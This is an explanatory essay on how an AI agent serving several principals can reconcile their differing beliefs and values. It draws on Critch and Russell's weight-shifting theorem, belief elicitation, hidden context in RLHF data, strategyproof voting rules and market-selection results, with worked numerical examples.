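Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that rational people can have different priors only if they also disagree about where those priors came from. Suppose someone is convinced that fleas sing, then learns that the conviction came from an experiment that altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs. Keeping the belief would seem irrational. Hanson thinks a similar problem arises if one sibling is more optimistic than another only because of chance differences in their genes.

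To make this precise, he introduces a *pre-prior*, which represents what a person would think before knowing which prior they or anyone else would receive. He requires that the two fit together:

pre-prior probability of an event, given everyone's priors = the probability that the person's own prior gives it

Suppose Alice and Bob are siblings. One gene makes people 90% sure that cakes are red, and another makes them 90% sure that cakes are green. Alice has the first and Bob has the second. By Hanson's condition, Alice's pre-prior must give red a 90% chance if the genes are assigned this way and a 10% chance if they are swapped. She must therefore believe that her genes are correlated with the cake's colour. But under the ordinary rules of inheritance, genes don't depend on the colour of a cake. If she accepts those rules, her pre-prior must give red the same chance in both cases, so she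 and Bob should have the same prior.

The condition also requires her to treat Bob's genes differently from her own. Once she knows her own prior, she must believe that learning his would give her no more information about the cake. Hanson applies this to two astronomers who know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must believe that the process that produced their own prior was correlated with the size of the universe, and that the other's prior was correlated with it only to the extent that it varied with their own. Neither genetics nor the way children copy adults offers much support for that belief.

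The weak point in Hanson's argument is the condition that Alice must endorse any prior she might have had, in the circumstances where she would have had it. Alice might reject this and say that if she had been born with Bob's gene, she would have been wrong about cakes. Such an answer is sometimes reasonable. A person who escaped a fanatical upbringing need not think they would have been right if they had never left it. But that person can usually point to something they have learned, while Alice can only appeal to the belief in question. Even if she accepts Hanson's argument, it gives her a reason to change her prior but does not determine what the new one should be.

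### Are people anything like this?

Critch rejects both of Aumann's assumptions as descriptions of people. He told Filan that they are far from accurate. If the theorem requires a score of 1 on some measure of agreement, he thinks real people might reach 0.3. A person's prior, as far as they have one, forms before they have had much chance to talk to others, and it reflects their genes and culture. He also doubts that disagreements are ever common knowledge. For example, two people who argue about whether the public needs privacy from AI systems may end up making opposite predictions about whether people without it will be distressed, but it may be that only one of them counts sweating and racing thoughts as distress. In Critch's experience, people who keep talking can always find some confusion, misunderstanding or difference in information behind an apparently persistent disagreement.

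His two objections have different implications. If priors differ, some disagreements should survive any amount of conversation. If longer conversation always uncovers a misunderstanding or a gap in information, few disagreements may really be about priors. The second objection is also awkward for his own theorem, which assumes common knowledge of the principals' beliefs.

Critch adds that people are not ideal Bayesians, since they change their minds by thinking, without any new evidence. So even people with the same evidence and the same prior beliefs can disagree because they haven't finished reasoning. The weight-shifting framework doesn't allow for this, which he considers a major shortcoming.

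### Trading information for weight

Critch and Russell recognise that their theorem applies only after the principals have finished learning from each other. They say it is enough that the disagreement persists and the agent cannot mediate it. If the robot carries out the colour bet for principals with conflicting laboratory reports, it follows the theorem's formula but gives them a plan both would reject after comparing the reports.

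Critch and Russell suggest that future work should help principals share information, perhaps in exchange for changes to their weights. Critch told Filan that an institution with more information might receive a small benefit for it, or sell it to the others, so that everyone ends up equally well informed. He thinks that an agent should generally leave people's preferences alone, but that differences in belief are an opportunity to learn.

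Such a trade can work when the information helps everyone. Suppose the cake is in one of two cupboards, the robot can open only one, and only Alice knows which is right. If the robot guesses and splits anything it finds, Bob expects 10. If Alice tells it where to look, it could give her a 40% chance of the whole cake and otherwise split it. Alice would then expect 24, instead of the 20 she would get from an even split, and Bob would expect 12. The robot can use this mixture if Alice's weight is exactly two thirds, because it is then indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to her.

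The trade fails when the information only determines who wins. Suppose Alice has secretly seen that the cake is red, and Bob is willing to make the colour bet. If she stays silent, she gets the whole cake, which is worth 30. She would do as well by telling the truth only if she were promised the whole cake, and Bob would not agree to that.

### Telling the causes apart

If disagreements come mainly from private information, the averaging rules lose most of their appeal. The agent should instead try to work out what the principals would believe if they shared all their information. It can then use those beliefs as its single set of probabilities, as the ex post view recommends, and respect everyone's informed preferences by using Harsanyi's fixed weights.

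If priors differ, the case for weight-shifting is much stronger. Aumann wrote that it makes sense to reconcile people's probabilities if this is an indirect way of exchanging information, but not if the differences are innate. An average of Alice's and Bob's priors may still be a fair compromise, but nobody has reason to think that this average, or an ex post agent's own prior, is more accurate than either of theirs.

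Disagreement caused by errors in reasoning also supports the ex post view, or the belief-neutral criterion, which assumes that some beliefs are distorted. Hanson's argument does too, since people who accept it have no good reason to bet on differences in belief that come from accidents of birth.

The simplest test is to let the principals exchange their evidence. If private information caused the disagreement, their estimates should converge, and sometimes both should move beyond where either began, as in the urn example, where both reports move from 0.1 to 100%. Merely meeting halfway would not produce that shift. Convergence alone is weaker evidence, because one person may defer to the other or get tired of arguing.

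Another test is to show both people the same new evidence. Alice's odds on red are 9 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 9, so hers are 81 times as high as his. Suppose they see evidence that both consider 100 times as likely if the cake is red as if it is not. Alice's probability rises to 99.9% and Bob's to about 92%. Their probabilities are now much closer, but her odds are still 81 times as high as his, as we should expect if they differ only in their priors and interpret evidence in the same way.

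Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, note that economists usually assume similar priors on the grounds that enough shared experience will remove any differences. But people may also disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose Alice is 90% confident that an object is red, while Bob gives it a 10% chance. Alice thinks a camera shows the right colour 80% of the time, but Bob thinks it is wired backwards and shows the wrong colour 80% of the time. If the camera shows red, Alice's probability rises to about 97% and Bob's falls to about 3%. Both have updated correctly given their beliefs about the camera, but they now disagree more than they did before seeing the picture.

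Alice and Bob could settle this by pointing the camera at a cake whose colour they already know. Principals who disagree about how a bridge will affect their country over thirty years have no such test. They can share documents and compare reasoning, but they may have to decide before anyone can tell whether the remaining disagreement comes from their priors or from information neither has thought to mention.

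## Can beliefs be separated from values, and will principals report them honestly?

Alice may favour plans that give her a red cake because she thinks red is 90% likely, or because she thinks the colours are equally likely but enjoys red cake nine times as much as green. An agent that adds up expected utilities doesn't need to know which is true. A red cake for her adds 27 to its total either way, since probability times utility is 0.9 × 30 in the first case and 0.5 × 54 in the second.

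An ex post agent does need to know whether choices come from beliefs or values. Suppose Bob's choices are the mirror image of Alice's. If they disagree about the colour, an ex post robot with equal weights splits the cake, as before. If they instead agree that each colour has a 50% chance, but Alice loves red cake and Bob loves green, each values a whole cake at 54 and half a cake at 36 when it is the colour they love, and at 6 and 4 when it is not. The bet then scores 54 whatever the colour, while the split scores 36 + 4 = 40. The robot should therefore carry out the bet, even though Alice and Bob make the same choices in both cases.

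### Why bets may not reveal beliefs

*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) discusses Mr. Smith, a surgeon whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. He thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. If she died, he would enjoy everything half as much, so he would rather win $60 if she lives (0.5 × 60 = 30) than $100 if she dies (0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25). An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to him either way will conclude from such bets that he gives her a two-thirds chance of surviving.

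| | Chance she lives | Value of $1 if she lives | Chance she dies | Value of $1 if she dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer infers | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| What Mr. Smith thinks | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

We get the lower row from the upper one by doubling the probability that she dies and halving the value of money in that state. The probabilities then add up to 4/3, so we divide both by 4/3. A bet that pays x if she lives and y if she dies is worth (2x + y)/3 in the upper row and (2x + y)/4 in the lower one. Every bet is worth a quarter less in the lower row, so both rows rank bets in the same order and we cannot distinguish them by observing choices.

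The same trick works for any beliefs. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general formula. If a person has probabilities p and utilities u, and q is any other distribution that rules out the same states, then multiplying the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s) gives a second description of the same choices, because

q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u = p(s) × u

An observer can detect some changes in a person's values from his bets. If Mr. Smith would become more cautious about money after his wife's death, his bets would violate one of Savage's axioms, and the observer would at least know that something was wrong. But if her death would simply halve his utilities, the observer could not detect the change.

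The error can be large. Baccelli imagines an expert who believes that a candidate will win an election, but hates him so much that she would no longer care about money if he won. She would bet nothing on his victory, so her bets suggest that she thinks it impossible. In a letter to Aumann, quoted by Tsakas, Savage called the problem serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

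### Evidence that separates them

The obvious remedy is to ask people what they believe and pay them for accuracy. A common method is the *quadratic scoring rule*, which deducts an amount proportional to the square of the forecast's error. Someone who values every dollar equally does best under this rule by reporting their true probability. But Mr. Smith values a dollar twice as much if his wife lives, so he does best by reporting two thirds, which reduces his error in that case. Tsakas points out that nearly all standard payment methods share this weakness, because choosing a report amounts to choosing a bet.

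His own solution adds a second uncertain event, the *proxy*, which the person doesn't care about for its own sake. In his example, a woman's husband is paralysed, and money would be worth more to her if he recovered. The husband joins a trial that gives half the patients a new drug and the rest a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which one he received. Her bets on which one he received therefore reveal her beliefs properly if they count only when he recovers, or only when he doesn't.

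Suppose these bets show that she gives an 80% chance that he had the drug if he recovers, and a 40% chance if he stays paralysed. She also knows that the overall chance of the drug is 50%. If q is her probability that he will recover, then

0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.5

so q is 25%. The chance that he receives the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%. Half of all patients receive the placebo, so she gives him a 10% chance of recovering on it. That is also what she believed before anyone mentioned the trial.

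The method assumes that the drug has no side effects that matter to her, that she accepts the 50% figure, and that she thinks the placebo makes no difference. We cannot confirm these assumptions from her choices, but they are much more plausible than the untestable assumption they replace, that she values money equally whether or not her husband recovers. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond actual choices, such as the hypothetical preferences in Karni, Schmeidler and Vind's theory.

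### Agreement in preference data

The same difficulty affects AI systems that learn from human comparisons. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people see two outputs and pick the better one. Developers fit a scoring function to these choices and then train the system to produce outputs with high scores. The data usually don't include people's reasons for their choices.

An agent that learned only from comparisons would miss the disagreement between the citizens in Mongin's bridge example. Both groups would choose to build the bridge, so the data would look the same as data from a country where everyone agreed about everything.

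Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, gave an early analysis of what such data leave out. They call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the scoring function's input *hidden context*. In their example, a chatbot advises students about college. Most of its users have high incomes and don't want to read about a grant for poor students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each loses 1 unit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while each of the others gains 10. The average gain from mentioning it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but four out of five comparisons favor leaving it out, so the chatbot learns not to mention it.

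Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks outputs by *Borda count*, the average probability that a person prefers an output to each alternative. This gives people a reason to lie, because someone whose favourite has one serious rival can help it by marking the rival as worse than everything else. The researchers also propose a method that estimates a range of scores for each output, where a wide range is a sign of hidden disagreement. In the bridge example, this method would find no disagreement, because everyone makes the same choice. Disagreement would appear only if people also compared the possible results, such as a bridge that transforms the country and one that only makes life more convenient.

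### Modelling what evaluators believe

Some researchers try to infer values from feedback while allowing for mistaken beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider a person judging short clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. One clip ends at the left edge. A person who wrongly believes that the left edge connects to the right edge, near the treasure, will prefer that clip. A learning system that assumes the person understands the grid will assign value to the left edge itself.

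Marklund and Van Roy instead model the value of a clip as the reward for what happens in it plus the person's own estimate of what will follow. If two clips end in the same place, the estimates cancel, and the choice between them depends only on what happened. They prove that a learner using this model can recover the person's goals even when their beliefs are false. The proof assumes that the person judges every clip by one consistent set of beliefs about the future.

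People can also be wrong about what they have just seen. In one early experiment, evaluators watched a simulated robot hand try to grasp a ball, and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest interpreting such approval as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. In their model, a person's feedback is the sum of the features they believe are present, weighted by how much they value each one.

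A developer who knows exactly what the evaluator believes may still be unable to determine the evaluator's values. Suppose that in every video the evaluator believes either that the hand is near the ball and grasping it, or that it is doing neither, and gives 10 points when it is doing both. Grasping could be worth all 10, or each feature could be worth 5. The evaluator's score for a video in which they believe the hand is near the ball but not grasping it would show which is true. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs across all observations cover every combination of features that can occur. They propose using large AI models to work out what evaluators believe, but have not tested this.

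Beliefs about what an AI system can do also affect feedback. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some people a video of a self-driving car handling traffic well, and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, faster in one and more cautiously in the other. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. Still, the videos probably changed what people expected of the car rather than how much they cared about safety, so a system that treated the choices as evidence of values alone would have learned different values from each group.

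These methods recover the goals of one evaluator at a time. To detect when people agree for opposing reasons, a developer would have to model each person separately, which is impossible if the data don't record who made each comparison.

### Alice understates her confidence

An agent could ask its principals for their beliefs and utilities instead of inferring them, but their answers affect what they get. Suppose the robot follows the weight-shifting rule, with starting weights of one half each. Bob truthfully reports a 10% chance of red. Alice believes the chance is 90% but reports 50%.

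The table shows each person's weight after the robot sees the colour, and how the robot then scores the three ways of dividing the cake.

| Colour | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | All to Alice | Split | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Green | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 7.5 | 14 | 13.5 |

Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and half if it is green. Based on her real beliefs, she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, compared with 27 if she tells the truth. Bob expects 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 instead of 27.

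The lie works because an honest report puts more of Alice's weight on red than she needs. She wins a red cake if her weight is more than twice Bob's, so any report above 20% is enough. The rest of her weight helps her if the cake is green, and any report below 55% gets her half of it. She does need a rough idea of what Bob will report. If he reported 30%, her report of 50% would get her only an even split, worth 20, while the truth would still get her 27.

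Bob can lie in the same way. If both report 50%, the robot always splits the cake and each expects 20. Neither can then gain by changing only their own report, provided that the robot splits the cake when two options tie. Both would be better off if both were honest, but if one is honest, the other gains by lying. When both lie, they lose the benefit of the colour bet, which was the rule's main attraction.

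Critch and Russell rule this problem out by assuming common knowledge, but they suggest future work on bargaining between parties who can partly detect each other's intentions. A simpler safeguard is to let the principals inspect the finished policy. Bob would see that he gets half of a green cake and none of a red one, which he values at 18. He will refuse if he can insist on an even split, but he may accept if his only alternative is to go without cake.

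### Averaging rewards exaggeration

An agent that averages beliefs creates the opposite temptation, which is to exaggerate. Suppose the robot weights Alice and Bob equally and must again choose between Alice's plan (she gets the cake if it is red, and otherwise nobody does) and Bob's plan (he gets the cake if it is green, and otherwise nobody does). With honest reports, the average chance of red is 50%, and both plans score 15. If Alice reports 91%, the average rises to 50.5%, and her plan wins by 15.15 to 14.85. Bob can respond by reporting 8%, and each then has a reason to keep exaggerating until both report complete certainty.

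A scoring rule would do little to stop this, because the expected penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration. Exaggerating by one point adds almost nothing to Alice's expected penalty and can get her a plan that she values at 27. With many principals, each report moves the average less, but principals still have an incentive to exaggerate.

Geometric averaging is more fragile, because a single report of 0% rules out a state, whatever the others report. If Alice reports that red is certain while Bob gives it 10%, the robot becomes certain of red. If Bob then reports that green is certain, every state is ruled out and the rule gives no answer. A designer could forbid reports of 0% and 100%, but a report of 99.99% would have nearly the same effect.

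### Rules that nobody can manipulate

Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, worked out which rules are *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody can ever gain by misreporting their beliefs or values, whatever the others report. They also require the rule to choose an act whenever it is everyone's favourite, which is much weaker than the ex ante Pareto principle. Their theorem applies when there are at least three outcomes and a person might rank them in any order.

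Under every such rule, each state belongs to one of the principals, and the outcome in that state is whatever its owner likes best. There are only three ways to assign the states, although a rule can use different ones for different groups of states:

- The rule can fix the owners in advance.
- One principal can choose, from a fixed list of events, the event they think most likely. They own the states in that event, and another named principal owns the rest.
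- Two principals can each start with an event, and swap if each thinks the other's event is more likely.

Swapping can produce the colour bet. Suppose Alice starts with green and Bob with red. If they report honestly, they swap, and each then expects 27 instead of 3. Neither can gain by lying, because a lie can only block a swap they want or cause one they don't.

But these rules can never split the cake. If Alice and Bob both gave red a 51% chance, they would not swap, and would expect 14.7 and 15.3, though both would prefer a split worth 20. In a more extreme example from Bahel and Sprumont, two city councillors are choosing a site for an airport. Each has a favourite site that the other considers worthless, and both value a third site at 99% of their favourite. No strategyproof rule of this kind can choose the third site. Bahel and Sprumont also prove that a strategyproof rule that always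 picks a Pareto-optimal act must follow one principal. So in their setting, every Pareto-optimal rule that gives more than one principal influence sometimes rewards lying.

At most two people can affect the outcome in any one state. To see why, suppose Ann, Bob and Chuck each own one of three states, and a rule rotates the ownership so that Ann owns the state she reports as most likely. She gives the states probabilities of 52%, 12% and 36%. She likes Bob's favourite outcome about as much as her own and considers Chuck's worthless. If she is honest, she owns the first state and Bob the second, so she has a 64% chance of an outcome she likes. If she claims the third state is most likely, she owns it and Bob owns the first, so her chance rises to 88%.

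Beliefs have even less influence when the state determines which outcomes are possible, as when the council's engineers might discover that some sites are unusable. A strategyproof rule can then use people's beliefs only to assign states in which the same sites are available. It could use the councillors' beliefs about a horse race, but not their beliefs about whether the ground can support an airport.

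The rules also treat people unequally, since they give particular states to particular people. Bahel (2024), in *Anonymous and Strategy-Proof Voting under Subjective Expected Utility Preferences*, studies rules that ignore who each person is. He has to weaken the requirement about unanimous favourites, and the rule can then choose between at most two outcomes in each state. In his example, ten friends are choosing between a day at the beach and a day at an amusement park. If at least seven prefer the beach, they go there, and if at most three do, they go to the park. If four to six prefer the beach, they vote on whether to visit the beach if it is cloudy and the park if it is sunny, or the reverse. Their beliefs about the weather affect the outcome only in this last case.

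These results are less discouraging for Alice and Bob than they look. Everyone knows that each of them wants the whole cake, and Bahel and Sprumont note that more rules are usually strategyproof when preferences are restricted in this way. Their model also excludes payments, which companies and countries can make to each other. And a rule might work well enough if people could gain by lying only if they knew exactly what the others would say.

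### What would settle the practical question

The theorems prove that people can gain by lying, but not how often they would lie. An experiment could measure this by giving pairs of people different evidence about the colour of a ball, so that the experimenters know roughly what each person should believe. The pairs would then report their beliefs to a program that divides a prize by the weight-shifting rule. If most people reported honestly even after practice, Alice's trick would have little practical importance. If reports drifted toward 50%, the rule would lose its advantage over an even split. Varying what people know about their partner's evidence would show how much lying depends on that knowledge.

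For preference data, developers could ask a sample of evaluators what they expect each option to lead to and which results they would prefer. If people who choose the same option rarely disagree in both their expectations and their preferences, comparisons alone may be good enough. Disagreement is more likely on questions such as the bridge, where the consequences are distant and people want different things, than on whether a chatbot has summarised an article well.

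## What happens over time to the principal who predicts badly

A robot that works for Alice and Bob for years settles a small bet between them with every observation, rather than the single bet it settles when it divides one cake, so the losses can add up. Suppose both report their beliefs honestly and start with equal weights. Every day the robot observes whether a certain event happens. Alice always gives it a 60% chance, which is correct, and Bob always gives it 50%.

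### How fast weight moves

When the event happens, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.6 and Bob's by 0.5, so the ratio of her weight to his grows by a factor of 1.2. When it doesn't happen, the ratio shrinks by a factor of 0.8. In a typical run of 100 days the event happens 60 times, and the ratio becomes

1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5

Bob then has about 12% of the weight. After 500 typical days the ratio is about 23,600 to 1, which leaves him 0.004%.

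Luck matters a lot at first. If the event happens 55 times in the first 100 days, Bob still has half the weight, but if it happens 65 times, he has less than 2%. He has about an 18% chance of having at least half the weight after 100 days, but only about a 1% chance after 500.

The average speed depends on a quantity called *relative entropy*, which measures how far a forecast p is from the true frequency q:

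D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The logarithm of the ratio grows each day, on average, by Bob's D minus Alice's. Alice's D is zero because she is right, and Bob's is about 0.02. For small errors, D is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so if Bob had said 55%, he would have taken nearly 400 days to fall to 12%.

How much cake Bob gets with 12% of the weight depends on how the robot can divide the cake and how he and Alice value their shares. If the robot has one cake a day and the usual three options, it gives Alice the whole cake once her weight is more than twice Bob's. This typically happens after about 35 days, so by day 100 Bob is getting no cake. If the robot could cut the cake anywhere, and Alice and Bob each valued a share by its logarithm, Bob would get 12% of the cake.

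Bob is still willing to agree at the start because he expects the event to happen on 50 of the first 100 days, which would give him about 88% of the weight.

### Better than the other principal

Alice can gain weight at Bob's expense even if her forecast is wrong. The table shows Bob's typical share of the weight for three pairs of forecasts, with the true frequency still at 60%.

| Alice's forecast | Bob's forecast | Day 10 | Day 100 | Day 500 |
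|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 45% | 12% | 0.004% |
| 80% | 30% | 29% | 0.02% | Almost nothing |
| 60% | Learns from experience | 27% | 11% | 5% |

In the second row, both principals are badly wrong, but Alice is less wrong and takes nearly everything much sooner than she did when she was exactly right. The economist Armen Alchian made the same point about competing firms in 1950: "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf" (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007).

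In the last row, Bob starts by treating every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. He soon forecasts about as well as Alice, but he never recovers what he lost while learning, and his share keeps shrinking slowly. The rule therefore favours a principal who was certain from the start and happened to be right over an open-minded one who had to learn the truth.

Two equally inaccurate principals do not keep equal weights either. Suppose a fair coin is tossed 100 times, and Alice gives heads a 60% chance on each toss while Bob gives it 40%. If 55 tosses land heads, Alice ends up with 98% of the weight, and if 45 do, Bob has 98%. The chance that one of them has at least 98% after 100 tosses is about 37%. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) shows that in a market with this structure, the two traders keep alternating as the wealthier one,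 and each repeatedly comes close to owning everything.

Overconfidence reduces a principal's weight especially sharply. If an event's true frequency is 90%, a forecast of 99% is slightly closer than one of 80%. But if Alice and Bob start with equal weights, Alice says 80%, Bob says 99%, and the event happens on 27 days out of 30, Bob ends up with less than 4% of the weight. In the extreme case, Bob calls something impossible and it happens. The robot then multiplies his weight by zero, and later correct predictions can't restore it. If every principal called it impossible, all the weights are zero and, as Critch and Russell note, their recursion allows the robot to do anything.

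### Two goals on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues observed this in FrozenLake, a small test world in which an agent crosses a grid, here with two possible goals. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of sending the agent to a neighbouring square it did not choose. The agent always knows where it is, so every move is evidence about which principal is right.

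The agent's best move depends on its position and the current weights. Desai and colleagues computed a policy with point-based value iteration, a standard approximation method that plans from a sample of possible beliefs. They used a sample of 331 beliefs, then ran the same policy in both worlds.

In the world where moves always succeed, the agent set out for goal 2, in the top right corner. Each successful move multiplied the ratio of Principal 1's weight to Principal 2's by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight successes the ratio had grown about sixfold, and at frame 9 the agent turned down towards goal 1. In the slippery world, the agent's first move slipped. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

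If Principal 1 had given each move even a 0.1% chance of slipping, it would not have been permanently excluded. One slip would have divided the ratio by 200, and 24 successful moves in a row would have restored it.

Desai and colleagues also estimated the reward the losing principal expected at each stage. For every configuration along the two routes, they averaged the reward over 100 simulations of the agent in the world that the loser believed in. Principal 2 expected a high reward throughout the eight successes, because its beliefs implied an 83% chance of at least one slip in eight moves, and a single slip would have won it everything. Its estimate fell sharply only when the agent turned. Principal 1's estimate collapsed at the first slip.

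The experiment confirms that a program can settle the bet as the theorem requires, and it suggests that a loser may stay content until quite late. It is weak evidence about anything else. It used one small grid and one pair of beliefs, and a single slip could refute one of those beliefs, so we can infer little about how fast the shift would happen in messier tasks. Desai and colleagues ran the simulations because they worried that losing parties "may be tempted to end cooperation", but their simulated principals could only watch. Whether a low expected reward tempts someone to leave depends on what they could get elsewhere, and the experiment did not include an alternative.

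### The same process in markets

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, found that markets take money away from traders who forecast badly, provided that traders are equally patient and choose how much to save. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every Pareto-optimal allocation in a broad class of economies. In those allocations, whether a trader survives in the long run depends only on beliefs and patience.

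The reason is nearly the same as in Critch's theorem. After t periods with history h, a Pareto-optimal allocation counts a trader's utility in proportion to

starting weight × (discount factor)ᵗ × the probability they gave to h

The *discount factor* measures patience as the value today of one unit of utility in the next period. The weight in Critch's recursion does not include this factor. When traders have logarithmic utility and equal discount factors, their shares of total wealth follow Bayes' rule exactly.

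Bob would agree to trades that ruin him because he is certain that the event will happen half the time in the long run. Blume and Easley explain that someone who is sure of a fixed frequency is also sure what the long-run average will be. Bob will therefore sell everything he would own in worlds where the event happens 60% of the time, and the actual world is one of them.

Patience can make up for inaccuracy. Blume and Easley define a trader's survival index as the logarithm of their discount factor minus the relative entropy of their beliefs, and traders without the highest index vanish. If Alice's discount factor is 0.95 and Bob's is 0.97, his index is slightly higher than hers, so she vanishes although her forecasts are perfect. Similarly, a principal of a shared agent who cares more about the distant future would keep more influence over it, even with somewhat worse forecasts.

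Inaccurate traders can also survive when the economy grows without limit, because survival then depends partly on the shape of their utility functions. They can survive too when the market is *incomplete*, meaning that people can't bet on everything they disagree about. In an example from Blume and Easley's survey, two equally patient traders save by buying a single asset. It doubles their money each period, but one of them always expects it to triple. The optimist saves more as a result, and after ten periods the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to under 2%. With more kinds of asset, the accurate trader could have bet against the optimist and won.

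A weight-shifting agent resembles a complete market because it settles every bet that its observations can decide. Its principals could make it more like an incomplete market by agreeing that certain observations will not affect their priority. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) simulates restrictions of this kind. There are two equally likely states and two traders, whose incomes move in opposite directions. One trader knows the odds, and the other believes one state has a 55% chance. In a complete market, the mistaken trader's average consumption falls from 0.493 to 0.432 over 100 periods, while average debt grows to about three years' income. This trader blames the losses on bad luck and still expects to prosper.

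The consumption ratio falls more slowly than the likelihood ratio because these traders value extra consumption less the more they have. Over 100 periods, the weight ratio falls by about 40%, while the consumption ratio falls by only about 22%.

When the traders can only save and borrow at a fixed return, the mistaken trader does much better. This trader is pessimistic about future income and saves as a precaution, which raises their average consumption to 0.526. Blume and colleagues also considered a borrowing limit, which caps how much a trader can lose, and a transaction tax, which only slows the loss. They scored each market by its worst result for the worse-off trader over a range of possible beliefs, with true odds of 50%. The complete market scored −2.139 and the restricted one −2.011, compared with −2 if both traders knew the odds. These figures come from a simple model in which traders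 can gain little from speculation except at each other's expense.

### Betting with influence

The *Kelly criterion* is a rule for how much to bet to maximize the average growth rate of your money. One way to follow it is to divide all your money between the possible outcomes in proportion to your probabilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each have 50 chips. Alice puts 30 on an event and 20 against it, while Bob puts 25 on each side. If the event happens, the pot of 100 is divided equally among the 55 winning chips, so Alice gets 54.5 and Bob gets 45.5. Bayes' rule would change equal weights in exactly the same way.

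In *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, the AI researcher Abram Demski therefore describes Critch's principals as making Kelly bets with their influence. He finds this puzzling. The usual reason for Kelly betting is that each doubling of your money is worth the same to you, but this is rarely true of influence. In the cake example, Bob gets half the cake whether he has 40% or 60% of the weight, and his share changes only when his weight crosses one third or two thirds. These thresholds play no part in the rule, but if Bob were staking influence for his own benefit, he would ignore small bets that could not take him across one and care a great deal about those that could.

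Demski concludes that the individual bets make sense for the group even when they don't make sense for each member. He calls them altruistic because together they keep the policy Pareto-optimal. The principals therefore have to accept the whole policy at the outset rather than arrive at it one bet at a time. Bob accepts it because of what he expects from it overall.

A comment on the post raises the possibility of fractional Kelly betting, where Alice and Bob each stake only part of their chips, such as half, so that the loser loses less. Demski replies that the agent would then make later decisions with the wrong weights, because the weights would have moved less than Pareto-optimality requires. Smaller stakes would still slow Bob's losses. Staking half is equivalent to betting everything on a forecast midway between your own and the weighted average of everyone's. In the example with forecasts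 of 60% and 50%, this cuts Bob's long-run rate of loss to about a quarter of what it is with full stakes, though he still loses nearly everything eventually.

Smaller stakes can help more when the principals err in opposite directions. Suppose the true frequency is 60%, Alice says 70% and Bob says 50%. With equal weights, their average is exactly right. Under full Kelly betting, Bob very slowly takes all the weight because his relative entropy is slightly lower, and the average drifts to 50%. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* likewise argues that market selection destroys the accuracy gained by balancing opposite biases. It also examines what happens when some traders' beliefs depend on the market consensus. If Alice and Bob stake only half as much, whoever falls far behind becomes the better forecaster, so neither disappears.

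### Rewarding accuracy and treating losers fairly

Defenders of the weight-shifting rule can argue that Bob agreed to it, knew what Alice believed, and would have gained if he had been right. A limit on how much he could lose would have stopped him from making a bet he wanted. Influence also moves to whoever understands the agent's surroundings better, which gives principals a reason to study them before they sign.

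The examples above weaken the case for rewarding accuracy. Equally poor forecasters can end up with 98% and 2% of the weight by luck, and someone who learns the truth can end up with less weight than someone who guessed it. Each principal also has a single weight for all topics, so a country that misjudges exchange rates loses influence over how a shared machine treats its rivers, even if it understands those rivers better than anyone.

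Critch regards the result as a description of what happens when people design an agent to be as attractive as possible to everyone beforehand, without also requiring fairness. He told Filan in 2020 that it is "not normative". In his hypothetical example, he agrees to use some recording software for their interview because he assumes that it protects his privacy, while Filan knows that it doesn't. He cooperates because of this mistake and suffers for it later. A weight-shifting agent would repeat this at every step for as long as it ran. When Filan asked how the paper might make the world worse, Critch said that someone might run the formula and that some of the people who had signed up eagerly would suffer badly because their beliefs were wrong, though he thought this unlikely.

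Filan replied that people already live with institutions that reward better information, such as the stock market. Critch agreed that the market encourages good prediction but pointed to the Occupy Wall Street protests as a sign that many people object to the results. Institutions with the money to forecast well gain more money, and everyone else falls further behind. Filan noted that people who know little about companies can protect themselves by buying a fund that holds the whole market.

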